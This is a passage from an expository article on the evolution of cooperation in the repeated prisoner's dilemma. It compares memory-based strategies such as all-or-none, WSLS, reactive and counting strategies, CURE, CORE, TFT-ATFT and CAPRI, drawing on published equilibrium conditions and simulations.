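In one simulation, Zhang, Wu and Wang let AON1 to AON50 compete, using Axelrod's payoffs and an error rate of 0.1%. AON16 was the most common. Strategies with shorter memories lost to strategies with longer memories that exploited them, while those with much longer memories cooperated too little with copies of themselves. The best length depends on the payoffs, the error rate and the other strategies present, so it may not be 16 under other conditions.

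AON2, which remembers two rounds, exploits WSLS, which remembers one. After an error, both defect in the next round. WSLS then cooperates because the last moves matched, but AON2 defects because the error is still within its two-round memory. This creates a new mismatch, and the same two rounds repeat until another error makes the moves match twice in a row. When errors are rare, the pair spends about a third of its time in mutual cooperation, a third in mutual defection and a third with AON2 exploiting WSLS. With b = 3 and c = 1, AON2 earns about 1.67 a round and WSLS about 0.33.

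All-or-none players need to have the same k to cooperate reliably. In *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), pairs with different values of k cooperated far less than pairs with the same value, and in some cases hardly at all. So a population that already plays WSLS cannot improve its defences by having a few players switch to AON2, because those players would mostly fail to cooperate with the rest.

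### Why a generous memory-1 strategy isn't enough

With one round of memory, a GTFT player can punish ALLD as severely as AON2 does. If it forgives with probability 1/(k + 1), it gives ALLD an average of b/(k + 1) a round, the same as AONk, so it resists ALLD at the same b/c. For k = 2, this is the (1, 1/3) strategy.

Hilbe and colleagues point out that unconditional cooperators (ALLC), which never lose payoff by retaliating, can replace generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), and that unconditional defectors (ALLD) can then invade.

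AON2 residents exploit ALLC instead. After a slip by either player, the AON2 player defects while the ALLC player cooperates, and this mismatch makes the AON2 player defect again. The AON2 player starts cooperating again only after two matching rounds in a row, each of which requires another error. In a long game with 1% errors, it cooperates with ALLC in only 3% of rounds. With b = 3 and c = 1, the ALLC mutant loses 0.90 a round while the residents earn 1.90. Among WSLS residents, which need only one matching round to start cooperating again, the same mutant earns 0.51. A second remembered round makes a cooperative population much safer from ALLC as well as from ALLD.

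AONk is still not evolutionarily stable in a game that never ends. A mutant can play differently for any finite number of rounds, follow AONk from then on, and have the same long-run average payoff. Hilbe and colleagues show that AONk becomes evolutionarily stable if later rounds count slightly less than earlier ones and k is large enough.

### Checking all 65,536 memory-2 strategies

The three requirements are plausible, but other strategies might sustain cooperation without meeting them, for example by waiting before punishing. To find out, Hilbe and colleagues searched for strict equilibria by testing every pure memory-2 strategy against all the others at an error rate of 1%. They did not need to test mutants with longer memories, because some pure memory-2 strategy is always a best response to a memory-2 resident.

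For b/c between 1 and 10, the search found 11 cooperative equilibria.

| Type of strategy | Number | Cooperation with its own kind | b/c above which it is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to AON2 | 4 | 95.1–95.2% | 1.526 |
| Equivalent to WSLS | 4 | 97.0–97.1% | 2.041 |
| Delayed versions of WSLS | 3 | 95.2–97.1% | 2.021–2.083 |

The thresholds are slightly above 1.5 and 2 because errors would have interrupted some of the cooperation that a defector gives up. The four versions of AON2 differ in rare situations, such as when both players make an error in the same round. One of the delayed strategies applies the WSLS rule to the round before last and ignores the last round, so it treats the odd and even rounds as two separate games. Delaying punishment this way uses two rounds of memory but needs as much benefit as WSLS does.

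The search also found many stable strategies that do not sustain cooperation. Fifteen, including ALLD and Grim, lead to mutual defection. With another eight, players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the rest, players defect for long periods until a particular sequence of errors starts them cooperating, and later errors end the cooperation. A second round of memory makes cooperation possible at a lower benefit, but cooperation is not the only stable outcome.

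### What evolves in simulations

To see which of these outcomes evolution favours, Hilbe and colleagues ran the standard simulation with 100 players, 10 million mutants, a cost c of 1 and an error rate of 0.1%. With memory-2 strategies, cooperation rose sharply once b/c passed 1.5. With memory-1 strategies, it rose more gradually and became substantial only above 2. These results fit the thresholds for AON2 and WSLS, respectively.

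The most common memory-2 strategies in each of ten runs at b = 3 looked more like AON2 than WSLS, even though memory-2 players could have used WSLS and it is stable at that benefit. They almost always cooperated after two rounds of mutual cooperation, and were otherwise most likely to cooperate if the players' moves had matched in both rounds.

The match with AON2 was only rough, and worse than the match between the successful memory-1 strategies and WSLS. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that selection acts weakly on many of the 16 probabilities because the histories they apply to seldom occur. Mutants also very rarely come close to AON2. About one random memory-1 mutant in 10,000 has all four probabilities within 0.1 of WSLS, but only one memory-2 mutant in 10¹⁶ has all sixteen within 0.1 of AON2. Evolution can succeed with a rough version of AON2, but each extra remembered round makes a good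 strategy harder to find by chance. At b/c = 1.2, an all-or-none strategy would need to remember five rounds, and Tkadlec and colleagues note that nobody knows whether evolution would find it.

The contrast between 1.5 and 2 also depends on the evolutionary process. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, used 1,000 players, frequent mutations, and mutants with many probabilities close to 0 or 1. Memory-1 strategies reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tested. When he allowed only pure strategies with a small error rate, memory-1 players fell short in all of them, while memory-2 players still reached the maximum. So a second round may matter less when players can randomize and new strategies appear often.

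### Remembering only how often players cooperated

Hilbe and colleagues repeated their simulations with counting strategies, which tracked how often each player had cooperated over the last one, two or three rounds. The most common strategies tended to cooperate if both players had cooperated equally often and to defect otherwise. This resembles all-or-none behaviour, but remembering more rounds no longer increased cooperation substantially.

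A weakness in the equal-count rule may explain this. Suppose the residents compare counts over two rounds, and a mutant defects whenever the counts are equal but cooperates whenever the resident has cooperated more often. The players settle into a three-round cycle in which the mutant exploits the resident twice and is then exploited once. The mutant earns (2b − c)/3 a round, which is more than b − c if b is below 2c. The two-round counting rule therefore needs at least as large a benefit as WSLS.

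AON2 avoids this problem because it checks each round separately. If each player has exploited the other once in the last two rounds, their counts are equal, but their moves did not match in either round. An AON2 player keeps punishing, while a counting player treats the players as even.

Counting strategies also lack the guarantee that some best response uses the same information as the resident. That guarantee comes from a theorem by Levínský and colleagues, described in *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026). The theorem applies when players can update their memory using only what they currently remember and the newest round, which a player who knows only the count cannot do. A counting strategy that does well against other counting strategies may therefore lose to one that uses the order of moves.

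### When players take turns

All-or-none strategies rely on both players seeing the same rounds when they choose their moves. In many natural exchanges, such as food sharing among vampire bats, one individual helps first and the other may return the help later. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) studies a version of the donation game in which players take turns and each can respond to the other's latest move.

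WSLS no longer corrects mistakes in this game. Each player compares its own last move with the other player's, and these are the last two moves in the sequence. If one player defects by mistake during mutual cooperation, the last two moves are a cooperation and a defection, so the next player defects. The following player sees two defections and cooperates. The next sees a defection and a cooperation, and defects again. The players then keep repeating two defections and one cooperation until another error occurs.

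In the alternating game with errors, a memory-1 strategy must sometimes randomize to sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium. One such strategy always cooperates after the other player cooperates and always defects after being exploited. After mutual defection, it cooperates with a probability close to 1 − c/b. None of these strategies is evolutionarily stable, because strategies such as ALLC and TFT can enter by neutral drift.

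Remembering a second round does little to restore stability when players take turns. Park and colleagues found that ALLD, which always defects, is then the only pure memory-2 strategy that is evolutionarily stable over a wide range of conditions. When players move simultaneously, many such strategies are stable, including several that cooperate at high rates.

Even so, the cooperation rates in their memory-2 simulations hardly differed between the two games. Park and colleagues explain that chance eventually removes even an evolutionarily stable strategy from a finite population. The amount of cooperation therefore depends on both how long cooperative strategies last and how quickly they return.

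## Is it the order of moves, their number or a running tally that matters?

All-or-none strategies check each remembered round separately. When Hilbe and colleagues let players remember only totals, a longer memory added little cooperation, which suggests that the order of moves matters. Glynatsi and colleagues studied this question using reactive-n strategies, which depend only on the other player's last n moves. They worked out exactly which of these strategies are partners for n = 2 and n = 3, and did the same for strategies that count the other player's cooperative moves over any number of rounds.

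### Which replies to a reactive player need testing?

If a resident's next move depends only on a mutant's last n moves, a mutant that remembers those moves already knows how likely the resident is to cooperate next. It learns nothing more from the resident's own past moves, so Press and Dyson's averaging argument works with the mutant's history alone. The mutant can be replaced by a player who, after each sequence of its own last n moves, cooperates as often as the mutant did after that sequence. The new player earns the same against the resident as the mutant did, and the resident's payoff is also unchanged. Glynatsi and colleagues call such a player's strategy self-reactive.

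For example, when TFT plays against a resident with the reactive strategy (3/4, 1/4), both players cooperate half the time, and all four outcomes are equally common. TFT cooperates after half of its own cooperations and half of its own defections, so its self-reactive replacement cooperates with probability 1/2 every round. With b = 3 and c = 1, TFT and its replacement both earn an average of 1 a round against this resident.

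Testing a resident strategy only against mutants from its own class can miss some of the payoffs that other mutants could reach. In their preprint, Glynatsi and colleagues matched one reactive-2 strategy with random mutants of three kinds. Memory-2 and self-reactive-2 mutants could reach the same range of payoffs, but reactive-2 mutants could reach only part of it.

There are still infinitely many self-reactive strategies, because each probability can take any value between 0 and 1. But the mutant's payoff is a ratio of two linear functions of any one of these probabilities, so as that probability goes from 0 to 1, the payoff always rises, always falls or stays the same. The payoff therefore reaches its maximum at 0 or 1, and some best reply uses only those two values. This leaves 16 strategies to test for n = 2 and at most 256 for n = 3.

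A deterministic self-reactive strategy ignores its opponent's moves and ends up repeating a fixed sequence of its own. If it remembers its last two moves, only six such sequences are possible: C, D, CD, CCD, CDD and CCDD.

### The conditions for two rounds

A reactive-2 strategy is defined by its probabilities of cooperating after the co-player's last two moves were CC, CD, DC or DD, with the older move listed first. A partner has to cooperate after CC, so the first probability is 1. Two of the six sequences set the limits on the other three probabilities.

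A mutant that alternates between C and D pays c once every two rounds. It receives b with probability p(CD) in one of the two rounds and p(DC) in the other. Over two rounds it earns b[p(CD) + p(DC)] − c, which must not exceed the 2(b − c) from full cooperation. ALLD receives b with probability p(DD) in every round, which must not exceed b − c. The conditions are therefore

[p(CD) + p(DC)]/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b) and p(DD) ≤ 1 − c/b.

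These two conditions are enough to rule out every other profitable mutant too. In any long sequence of moves, each switch from C to D comes before a switch back, so the histories CD and DC occur equally often. Let each of them make up a share w of all rounds, let DD make up a share v, and let m be the average of p(CD) and p(DC). The mutant's payoff then falls short of b − c by

2w[b(1 − m) − c/2] + v[b(1 − p(DD)) − c].

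If both conditions hold, neither bracket is negative, so no mutant can earn more than b − c, however much it remembers.

At b/c = 2, the average of p(CD) and p(DC) can be at most 3/4, and p(DD) at most 1/2. TFT is (1, 0, 1, 0) in this notation, so it meets both limits, with an average of 1/2 and a p(DD) of 0. Tit-for-two-tats is (1, 1, 1, 0), and its average of 1 is too high at any b/c, because the limit is always below 1. The next table shows what each sequence earns per round with b = 2 and c = 1. For comparison, residents earn 1 per round from each other.

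| Mutant repeats | Against TFT | Against tit-for-two-tats | Against (1, 3/4, 3/4, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CD | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| CCD | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| CDD | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| CCDD | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-two-tats resists ALLD but never punishes an alternator, which gets b in every round and loses c in only half of them. The strategy in the last column is as generous as a partner can be. Every opponent earns exactly 1 against it, just as every opponent earns b − c against GTFT at its highest safe level of forgiveness.

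### When order matters for stability

With two rounds of memory and donation-game payoffs, only the average of p(CD) and p(DC) matters, so a player can respond to a defection at once or wait a round. TFT and a delayed TFT that copies the move before last, (1, 1, 0, 0), are both partners.

Glynatsi and colleagues show that a reactive-3 strategy has to withstand opponents that repeat any of five sequences: D, CD, CCD, CDD and CCDD. For each sequence, the resident's probability of cooperating, averaged over the histories it sees while its opponent repeats that sequence, can be at most 1 − fc/b, where f is the share of defections in the sequence. Two histories with the same number of defections can belong to different sequences, so with three rounds of memory they are no longer interchangeable.

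With b = 2 and c = 1, a strategy meets all five conditions if it always cooperates after CCC, CCD, DCC and DCD, and cooperates with probability 1/2 after the other four histories. Swapping its responses to CCD and CDC, which both contain one defection, raises an alternator's payoff from 1 to 1.5 a round. An alternator produces only the histories CDC and DCD, and the new strategy always cooperates after both.

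Under Axelrod's payoffs, the order of moves matters even when a strategy remembers only two rounds. The strategy (1, 1/3, 1, 1/2) is a partner, because none of the six sequences earns more than 3 against it. Swapping its middle two probabilities gives (1, 1, 1/3, 1/2), which punishes defection later. A mutant that repeats CCDD earns 3.125 against this second strategy, because it gets the temptation payoff of 5 both times it defects. In the donation game, defecting saves c whatever the other player does. Under Axelrod's payoffs, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so a mutant benefits from defecting while the resident is still likely to cooperate.

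### The rule for counting

Counting strategies have a much simpler condition. If the other player defected k times in the last n rounds, a partner may cooperate with probability at most

1 − (k/n)(c/b).

Each remembered defection lowers the limit by c/(nb). With n = 4 and b/c = 2, that is 1/8 per defection:

| Defections in the last four rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cooperation probability | 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

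The probability after no defections must be exactly 1. The other limits are necessary because a mutant can repeat an n-round sequence containing k defections. Its last n moves then always contain k defections, so it faces the same probability in every round.

We can show that the limits are sufficient by spreading the mutant's costs evenly over its memory window. A mutant that cooperated in n − k of the last n rounds has an average cost of c(n − k)/n per round, and it receives b with the probability set for k defections. If that probability is within the limit, the mutant's expected benefit minus its average cost is at most b − c. This is true for every k, and therefore for any mixture of values of k. The proof places no limit on the mutant's memory and doesn't require the mutant to count.

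Under this rule, counting over more rounds also changes little for the most generous strategies. A single defection stays in the window for n rounds and lowers the defector's payoff by c/n in each. The total loss is c, the same amount the defector saved, so a longer window only spreads the penalty over more rounds. These strategies also correct mistakes equally well whatever their n, because each defection leads to an average of c/b further defections by the other player. At b/c = 2 and an error rate of 1%, two such players cooperate 98.0% of the time, whether they count over one round or ten.

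Errors complicate the equilibrium conditions. Glynatsi and colleagues show that if errors are very rare, a mutant can gain at most a tiny amount against almost all of these partners. They also found some strategies that sustain cooperation in an exact equilibrium when the error rate is above zero, by fixing the opponent's payoff. With one round of memory, only GTFT does this. Longer memories allow versions that delay punishment. Whether any other reactive strategies work is an open question.

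### Does evolution find these partners?

Glynatsi and colleagues ran the standard simulation with 100 players, b = 1, c = 0.5 and a selection strength of 1. In each of 20 runs per class, they recorded the resident strategy that withstood the most mutants. These strategies nearly always cooperated after full cooperation, and their other cooperation probabilities were within the limits for partners. Across different costs and selection strengths, cooperation was common only when partners were common too.

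Longer memory increased cooperation much more among reactive-n players than among counting players, who track only how many times the other player defected. Knowing when the defections happened therefore helped cooperation evolve, although a strategy can be a partner using only the count.

The successful reactive-2 strategies were also more likely to defect if the other player had defected in the last round than if it had defected in the round before. The equilibrium condition doesn't explain this, because it depends only on the average of the two probabilities. It happens because the residents are only close to being partners, cooperating with a probability of perhaps 0.99 after full cooperation, and such near-partners withstand mutants better if they punish promptly.

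Part of the advantage of sequences may come from the ratio of partners to defectors, which Glynatsi and colleagues define as strategies that keep mutual defection stable. They found that this ratio rises with n for both sequences and counts. The conditions above, and the matching ones for defectors, give the following figures at b/c = 2. The partner column is the share of partners among strategies that always cooperate after full cooperation, and the defector column is the share of defectors among strategies that always defect after full defection.

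| Memory | Partners | Defectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Two rounds, count only | 37.5% | 12.5% | 3 |
| Two rounds, full sequence | 43.8% | 6.3% | 7 |
| Three rounds, count only | 27.8% | 2.8% | 10 |
| Three rounds, full sequence | 36.3% | 0.1% | About 370 |

Among random strategies, partners become rarer as memory grows, but defectors become rarer much faster. A defector strategy must not make any pattern of cooperation profitable for the other player, and a longer memory contains more patterns. Players who see the full sequence can respond differently to more of these patterns, so a random strategy is more likely to make at least one of them profitable.

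### Why studies disagree about counting

Stewart and Plotkin concluded that longer memory makes cooperation easier to evolve, even though their players only count past moves. This appears to conflict with Hilbe et al. and Glynatsi et al., who found that counting brings only small gains.

The games are more similar than they seem. Stewart and Plotkin study public-goods games, in which each contribution costs C and produces a benefit B that all players share equally. With two players, a contributor gets half of B back, so the game is a donation game with b = B/2 and c = C − B/2. Stewart and Plotkin also consider larger groups, but they found the benefit of memory mainly in small ones.

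The studies differ more in what the players count. Stewart and Plotkin's players keep separate totals for their own and the other players' cooperation, while a reactive counting player ignores its own moves. When Glynatsi and colleagues let players count both, longer memory did increase cooperation, but by less than it did with full sequences. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the counting players in the 2017 simulations also kept both totals and gained little.

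The measure of success probably matters more. Stewart and Plotkin mainly calculate what fraction of cooperative strategies is robust, and compare it with the same fraction for strategies that always end in defection. A cooperative strategy is robust if it can resist mutants that do not sustain cooperation among themselves. ALLC players do cooperate with each other, so this measure ignores the drift towards ALLC that often ends cooperation. Glynatsi and colleagues instead measure how much players cooperate over millions of mutations, which includes the effects of drift.

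As the table above shows, counting over three rounds instead of one raises the ratio of partners to defectors from 1 to 10, yet longer counts raised cooperation only a little in the simulations. Stewart and Plotkin did check their predictions with simulations, so their result does not rest on calculated fractions alone.

The disagreement has also narrowed. In their preprint, Glynatsi and colleagues called the effect of longer counts negligible, but in the published version they say only that counting considerably dampens the benefit of memory. Longer counts probably help somewhat, but less than remembering the order of the same moves.

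### Keeping one balance for the whole game

A counting player with a window has to remember the whole sequence, but a player who never drops old moves can manage with a single number. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, propose a strategy of this kind, which they call CURE. The player keeps track of

d = (other player's defections so far) − (own defections so far),

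and cooperates as long as d is no higher than a fixed tolerance Δ.

Suppose two CURE players have a tolerance of 1 and Alice defects twice by mistake. Bob's balance rises to 2, so he defects once, which brings it back to 1. Alice does not retaliate, because she has still defected once more than Bob has. Two TFT players would have kept punishing each other.

Most single mistakes do not lead to retaliation. With a tolerance of 1 and rare errors, the balance between two CURE players is −1, 0 or 1 about equally often, so a mistake pushes it over the limit roughly one time in three. According to Li and colleagues' formula, the pair cooperates 98.7% of the time at an error rate of 1%. Two WSLS players cooperate 97.1% of the time. With a tolerance of 3, CURE players reach 98.9%, close to the 99% for two ALLC players.

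CURE also gives both players the same long-run payoff, whoever the opponent is. Without errors, the balance rises only when the opponent defects and the CURE player cooperates, and it falls only in the reverse case. Because the CURE player defects exactly when the balance is above Δ, the balance never goes above Δ + 1 or below zero. In the donation game, each defection against a cooperator puts the defector b + c ahead. With b = 3, c = 1 and a tolerance of Δ = 1, the opponent can never be more than 8 ahead in total, which makes no difference to the average over an endless game. Li and colleagues prove that long-run payoffs are also equal when players make errors.

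CURE is a Nash equilibrium when there are no errors, because an opponent has to earn the same as the CURE player and two players can't average more than b − c each. This holds for any b greater than c, while each all-or-none strategy needs b/c to be above some higher threshold. Against CURE, ALLD gets a few rounds of cooperation at the start and almost none afterwards.

Unlimited memory is important here because players who compare counts over only the last two rounds forget a mutant's older defections, so the mutant can exploit them repeatedly. A CURE player would still count those defections.

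With errors, ALLC has a small advantage over CURE, since it loses nothing to retaliation. At b = 3, c = 1, a 1% error rate and a tolerance of 1, an ALLC mutant earns 1.980 a round among CURE players, who earn 1.973 from each other. This advantage disappears as errors become rarer and is smaller than the one ALLC has in a (1, 1/3) population. But it means that selection does not keep ALLC out of a CURE population, whereas it does keep ALLC out of a WSLS population.

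### How CURE does against shorter memories

Li and colleagues first introduced CURE as 0.1% of a large population that otherwise used a single strategy. They used Axelrod's payoffs, a tolerance of 1 and error rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. CURE invaded six of nine resident strategies:

- ALLD
- TFT
- contrite tit-for-tat
- GTFT with forgiveness 0.3
- an extortionate strategy
- HardMajority, a strict version of the majority rule

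CURE did not invade ALLC or SoftMajority, a more lenient majority rule, because both already cooperate at high rates. Against WSLS, CURE had to make up 48.8% of the population to spread when the error rate was 1%, and 36.8% when it was 10%. CURE and WSLS players don't cooperate well with each other, and over a long game all four outcomes of a round are equally common.

In a tougher test, CURE competed with 14,641 memory-1 strategies, which covered every combination of 11 possible values, between 0.01 and 0.99, for the four probabilities of cooperating that define such a strategy. All strategies started with equal shares of the population, which then grew or shrank according to payoff. Most players eventually adopted CURE, whether its tolerance was 1 or 2 and with or without a continuing supply of new mutants, whereas the population without CURE ended up as a mixture of strategies similar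 to GTFT.

The most common strategy depended on the reward R for mutual cooperation. With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, it was CURE when R was below 3.625, a GTFT-like strategy between 3.625 and 3.675, and WSLS above that. A running balance therefore helped most when R was low, which is also when WSLS is weak.

These results do not contradict Press and Dyson's theorem, because a mixed population contains many different opponents, and a strategy that tracks the balance of past defections adjusts to each. Every strategy, including CURE, was also present from the start, whereas a good memory-2 strategy in the standard simulation must first appear by a lucky mutation. Li and colleagues got similar results when they tested CURE against some memory-2 and memory-3 strategies, but these were a small selection from two very large classes.

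### Counting matches instead of defections

Zhang and colleagues designed coordinated reciprocity (CORE), which also keeps a single number, θ, but uses it to record how well the players' moves have matched. θ starts at 0 and can rise no higher than a threshold, θ*. The player cooperates only when θ is at this threshold. After each round, θ changes as follows.

| Current θ | Moves matched | Moves did not match |
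|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rises to 1 | Stays at 0 |
| Between 0 and θ* | Rises by 1 | Falls by 1 |
| θ* | Stays at θ* | Falls to 0 |

All-or-none strategies can use the same kind of number, except that any mismatch resets it to 0. With a threshold of 1, CORE is WSLS, and with a threshold of 2 it is AON2. CORE and all-or-none strategies differ only at thresholds of 3 or more, where a CORE player can lose one point during a punishment without starting again. At these thresholds, CORE also has infinite memory depth, despite having only θ* + 1 states. This is because matches and mismatches can alternate for any length of time while θ moves either between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 2, and a player who sees only that stretch of the game can't tell which pair of values θ is moving between.

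CORE is an equilibrium if

θ* ≥ c/(b − c),

which is the same condition as for AONk with k = θ*. The smaller penalty for mismatches doesn't make cooperation stable at any lower benefit. It also helps only slightly in games between identical players. At an error rate of 1%, two CORE players with a threshold of 10 cooperate 82.3% of the time, compared with 81.2% for two AON10 players.

The difference is much greater when the players' thresholds differ. AON3 and AON4 players keep interrupting each other's return to cooperation, just as WSLS and AON2 players do. Two CORE players with thresholds of 3 and 4 start by defecting, and their moves first differ in the fourth round, when only one cooperates. That player's tally returns to 0, but the other's only drops from 3 to 2. After two more mismatches, the tallies happen to reach their thresholds together, and both players cooperate from round 14.

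A CORE mutant with a slightly different threshold can therefore cooperate with the residents, which makes it easier for a population to evolve towards a better threshold. When Zhang and colleagues let thresholds from 1 to 50 compete, a moderate one was always the most common, for the same reasons as among all-or-none strategies.

### CORE against memory-1 and memory-2 strategies

In contests between two strategies at b = 1.5, c = 1 and a 0.1% error rate, CORE could take over from a smaller starting share than its rival could when the rival was TFT, WSLS or an extortionate strategy. ALLD had this advantage over CORE when CORE's threshold was 3, but not at higher thresholds. Without errors, CORE plays against ALLD exactly as AONk does with k = θ*, so both need the same share of the population to spread, c/[θ*(b − c)]. At these payoffs that share is 2/θ*, which is below one half when the threshold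 is above 4.

CURE did slightly better than CORE in a direct contest. Adding ALLC changed the result, because ALLC could spread among CURE players and CORE could then exploit ALLC, as WSLS does after a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues then added CORE to the full set of 16 pure memory-1 strategies, and separately to all 65,536 pure memory-2 strategies. They used a finite population, rare mutants and strong selection. Without CORE, cooperation stayed low in both cases. With CORE at a threshold of 8 or more, cooperation rose sharply and CORE became the most common strategy, even among the 65,537 strategies in the larger set. When they also included CURE with a tolerance of 3, CORE with a threshold of 10 was still more common.

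The paper's text gives b/c as 1.2 for these simulations, but a figure caption gives b as 2. The lower value fits the results better. At 1.2, a CORE player needs a threshold of at least 5, and no pure memory-1 or memory-2 strategy can sustain cooperation in equilibrium. At 2, AON2 would already be stable.

The rivals in this test were also easier to beat than they could have been, because they couldn't use randomness, which lets short-memory players cooperate when the benefit is low. GTFT, for example, can still deter defectors at b/c = 1.2 if it forgives at most about one defection in six, but it was not tested. CURE faced probabilistic memory-1 strategies, including many that resembled GTFT, so its success is stronger evidence that a whole-game tally can beat a short memory. Neither strategy has faced the full range of probabilistic memory-2 strategies.

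## Can a strategy cooperate fully and never be outscored?

CURE cooperates almost fully with its own kind and never earns less than its opponent in the long run, but it must keep a tally of the whole game. Doing both while remembering only a few rounds is harder, because the two aims conflict. In *Partners or rivals?*, Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015) contrast partner strategies, which secure mutual cooperation, with competitive strategies, which never earn less than any opponent and which later papers call rivals. With b = 3 and c = 1, a GTFT player with forgiveness 1/3 is a partner but not a rival, because ALLD outscores it. ALLD and extortionate strategies are rivals, but they earn nothing against their own kind.

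If the game can end, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a partner is never the first to defect and a rival can never be the first to cooperate. If a rival cooperated first, an ALLD opponent would take b and give nothing back. In an endless game, losing one round doesn't change the average payoff, so TFT is both a partner and a rival as long as nobody makes mistakes. With errors, TFT is still a rival, but it cooperates with another TFT player only half the time. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, explain that being both is difficult because a partner has to forgive a mistaken defection and a rival has to punish a deliberate one, but the two look the same. They call a strategy that is both a partner and a rival when errors are rare a friendly rival.

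Being both matters in evolution because population size affects which aim selection rewards. In a population of two, a mutant spreads if it earns more than its only opponent, so selection favours rivals. In a large population, residents mostly meet each other, so it pays to be a partner. A friendly rival does well in both. Let Y be a friendly rival and X any mutant. Two players can't average more than b − c each, and X never earns more than Y when they meet, so

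π(X,X) ≤ π(Y,Y), π(X,Y) ≤ π(Y,Y) and π(X,Y) ≤ π(Y,X).

The middle inequality makes Y a Nash equilibrium. Adding all three inequalities gives the robustness criterion for large populations. Murase and Baek prove that no mutant replaces a friendly rival with a probability above 1/N, for any population size N and any strength of selection. Their proof holds for any b greater than c, and the strategy doesn't depend on the payoffs. A GTFT player, by contrast, has to know b/c to choose a safe level of forgiveness.

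### Why one remembered round is not enough

A memory-1 friendly rival would have to cooperate after CC, to sustain cooperation, and defect after DD, because otherwise ALLD could exploit it again and again. It therefore has the form (1, p₂, p₃, 0). The equation behind zero-determinant strategies then reduces to

v₂(1 − p₂) = v₃p₃,

where v₂ is the share of rounds in which the opponent exploits the player, and v₃ is the share in which the player exploits the opponent. To keep v₂ from exceeding v₃, the player needs p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1.

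Suppose two such players meet. Slips interrupt mutual cooperation and mutual defection equally often, and each slip leads to a round in which the moves differ. From there, the pair moves to mutual cooperation with probability p₂p₃ and to mutual defection with probability (1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). The second probability minus the first is 1 − p₂ − p₃, which is never negative. The pair therefore spends at least as much time in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation, and cooperates in at most half of its moves. TFT already reaches this limit, so randomizing can't increase cooperation.

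### Two rounds: TFT and its opposite

Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, searched all 65,536 pure memory-2 strategies for friendly rivals that also earn more than ALLC when the two meet, so that ALLC cannot drift into the population. Four strategies qualified. They differ only in what they do after both players make an error in the same round, and only one of them always recovers from this. Without the requirement about ALLC, Murase and Baek later counted eight friendly rivals. These eight are the only strategies that belong both to the 7,639 memory-2 strategies that cooperate fully with themselves when errors are rare and to the 2,144 that are rivals.

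Yi and colleagues chose TFT-ATFT, which normally plays TFT. After defecting by mistake, it switches to anti-tit-for-tat, doing the opposite of the other player's last move. It returns to TFT once mutual cooperation resumes, or if the other player defects against it twice in a row. Remembering two rounds is enough for this, because a player can compare its last move with the one TFT would have required.

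Suppose Alice slips while two TFT-ATFT players are cooperating, with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |

Bob plays tit-for-tat throughout. Alice defects in round 2 because Bob cooperated in round 1, and cooperates in round 3 because he defected in round 2. By the end of round 3, each has exploited the other once. Bob can't use Alice's anti-tit-for-tat mode to exploit her repeatedly, because only her own slips trigger it.

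When a TFT-ATFT player slips against ALLC, ALLC goes on cooperating, so the TFT-ATFT player goes on defecting until either player slips again. When errors are rare, this defection takes up about a third of the game, and an ALLC mutant earns about 1 a round while the residents earn nearly 2 from each other.

Yi and colleagues then let TFT-ATFT compete with the 16 pure memory-1 strategies in an infinite population, with a 1% error rate and occasional mutation. It took over almost the whole population from 99.3% of 4,854 starting mixtures. But they used b = 2c, the level at which WSLS stops resisting ALLD, so one of TFT-ATFT's main cooperative competitors was weak. They did not test it against other memory-2 strategies.

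### Three rounds: CAPRI

Yi and colleagues expected a third remembered round to bring only minor improvements. To test this, Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to find every friendly rival among the 1.84 × 10¹⁹ pure memory-3 strategies. This was feasible because they tested each strategy on its own instead of against all the others. To test a strategy for rivalry, they drew a graph linking each history to those that could follow it, and labelled each link with the strategy's payoff minus its opponent's. An opponent can pull ahead indefinitely by repeating a loop with a negative total, but only if the graph contains such a loop, however much the opponent remembers.

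Murase and Baek found 7,018,265,885,034 friendly rivals, or about one strategy in 2.6 million. About 61% of them also earn more than ALLC. These recover from a mistake in 839 different patterns. The most common pattern is also the shortest, and it interrupts mutual cooperation for only two rounds, compared with three for TFT-ATFT.

One of the strategies with this short recovery is CAPRI, named after its five rules:

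1. Cooperate after three rounds of mutual cooperation.
2. Accept punishment: after mistakenly defecting, cooperate while the other player defects once, and then continue to cooperate.
3. Punish: if the other player breaks mutual cooperation, defect once, then cooperate again if the other player accepted it.
4. Recover: if either player cooperates during mutual defection, start cooperating.
5. In all other cases, defect.

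If Alice and Bob both play CAPRI and Bob defects by mistake while they are cooperating, Alice defects in the next round and Bob cooperates. Each earns 3 in the round they defect and −1 in the other, and both cooperate from the third round. If two mistakes close together leave both players defecting, a single mistaken cooperation is enough to end the mutual defection. Two CAPRI players therefore cooperate almost all the time when errors are rare.

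Now suppose Bob tries to exploit this quick forgiveness. He defects, accepts his punishment, and defects again as soon as Alice forgives him.

| Round | Alice (CAPRI) | Bob | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 3 |
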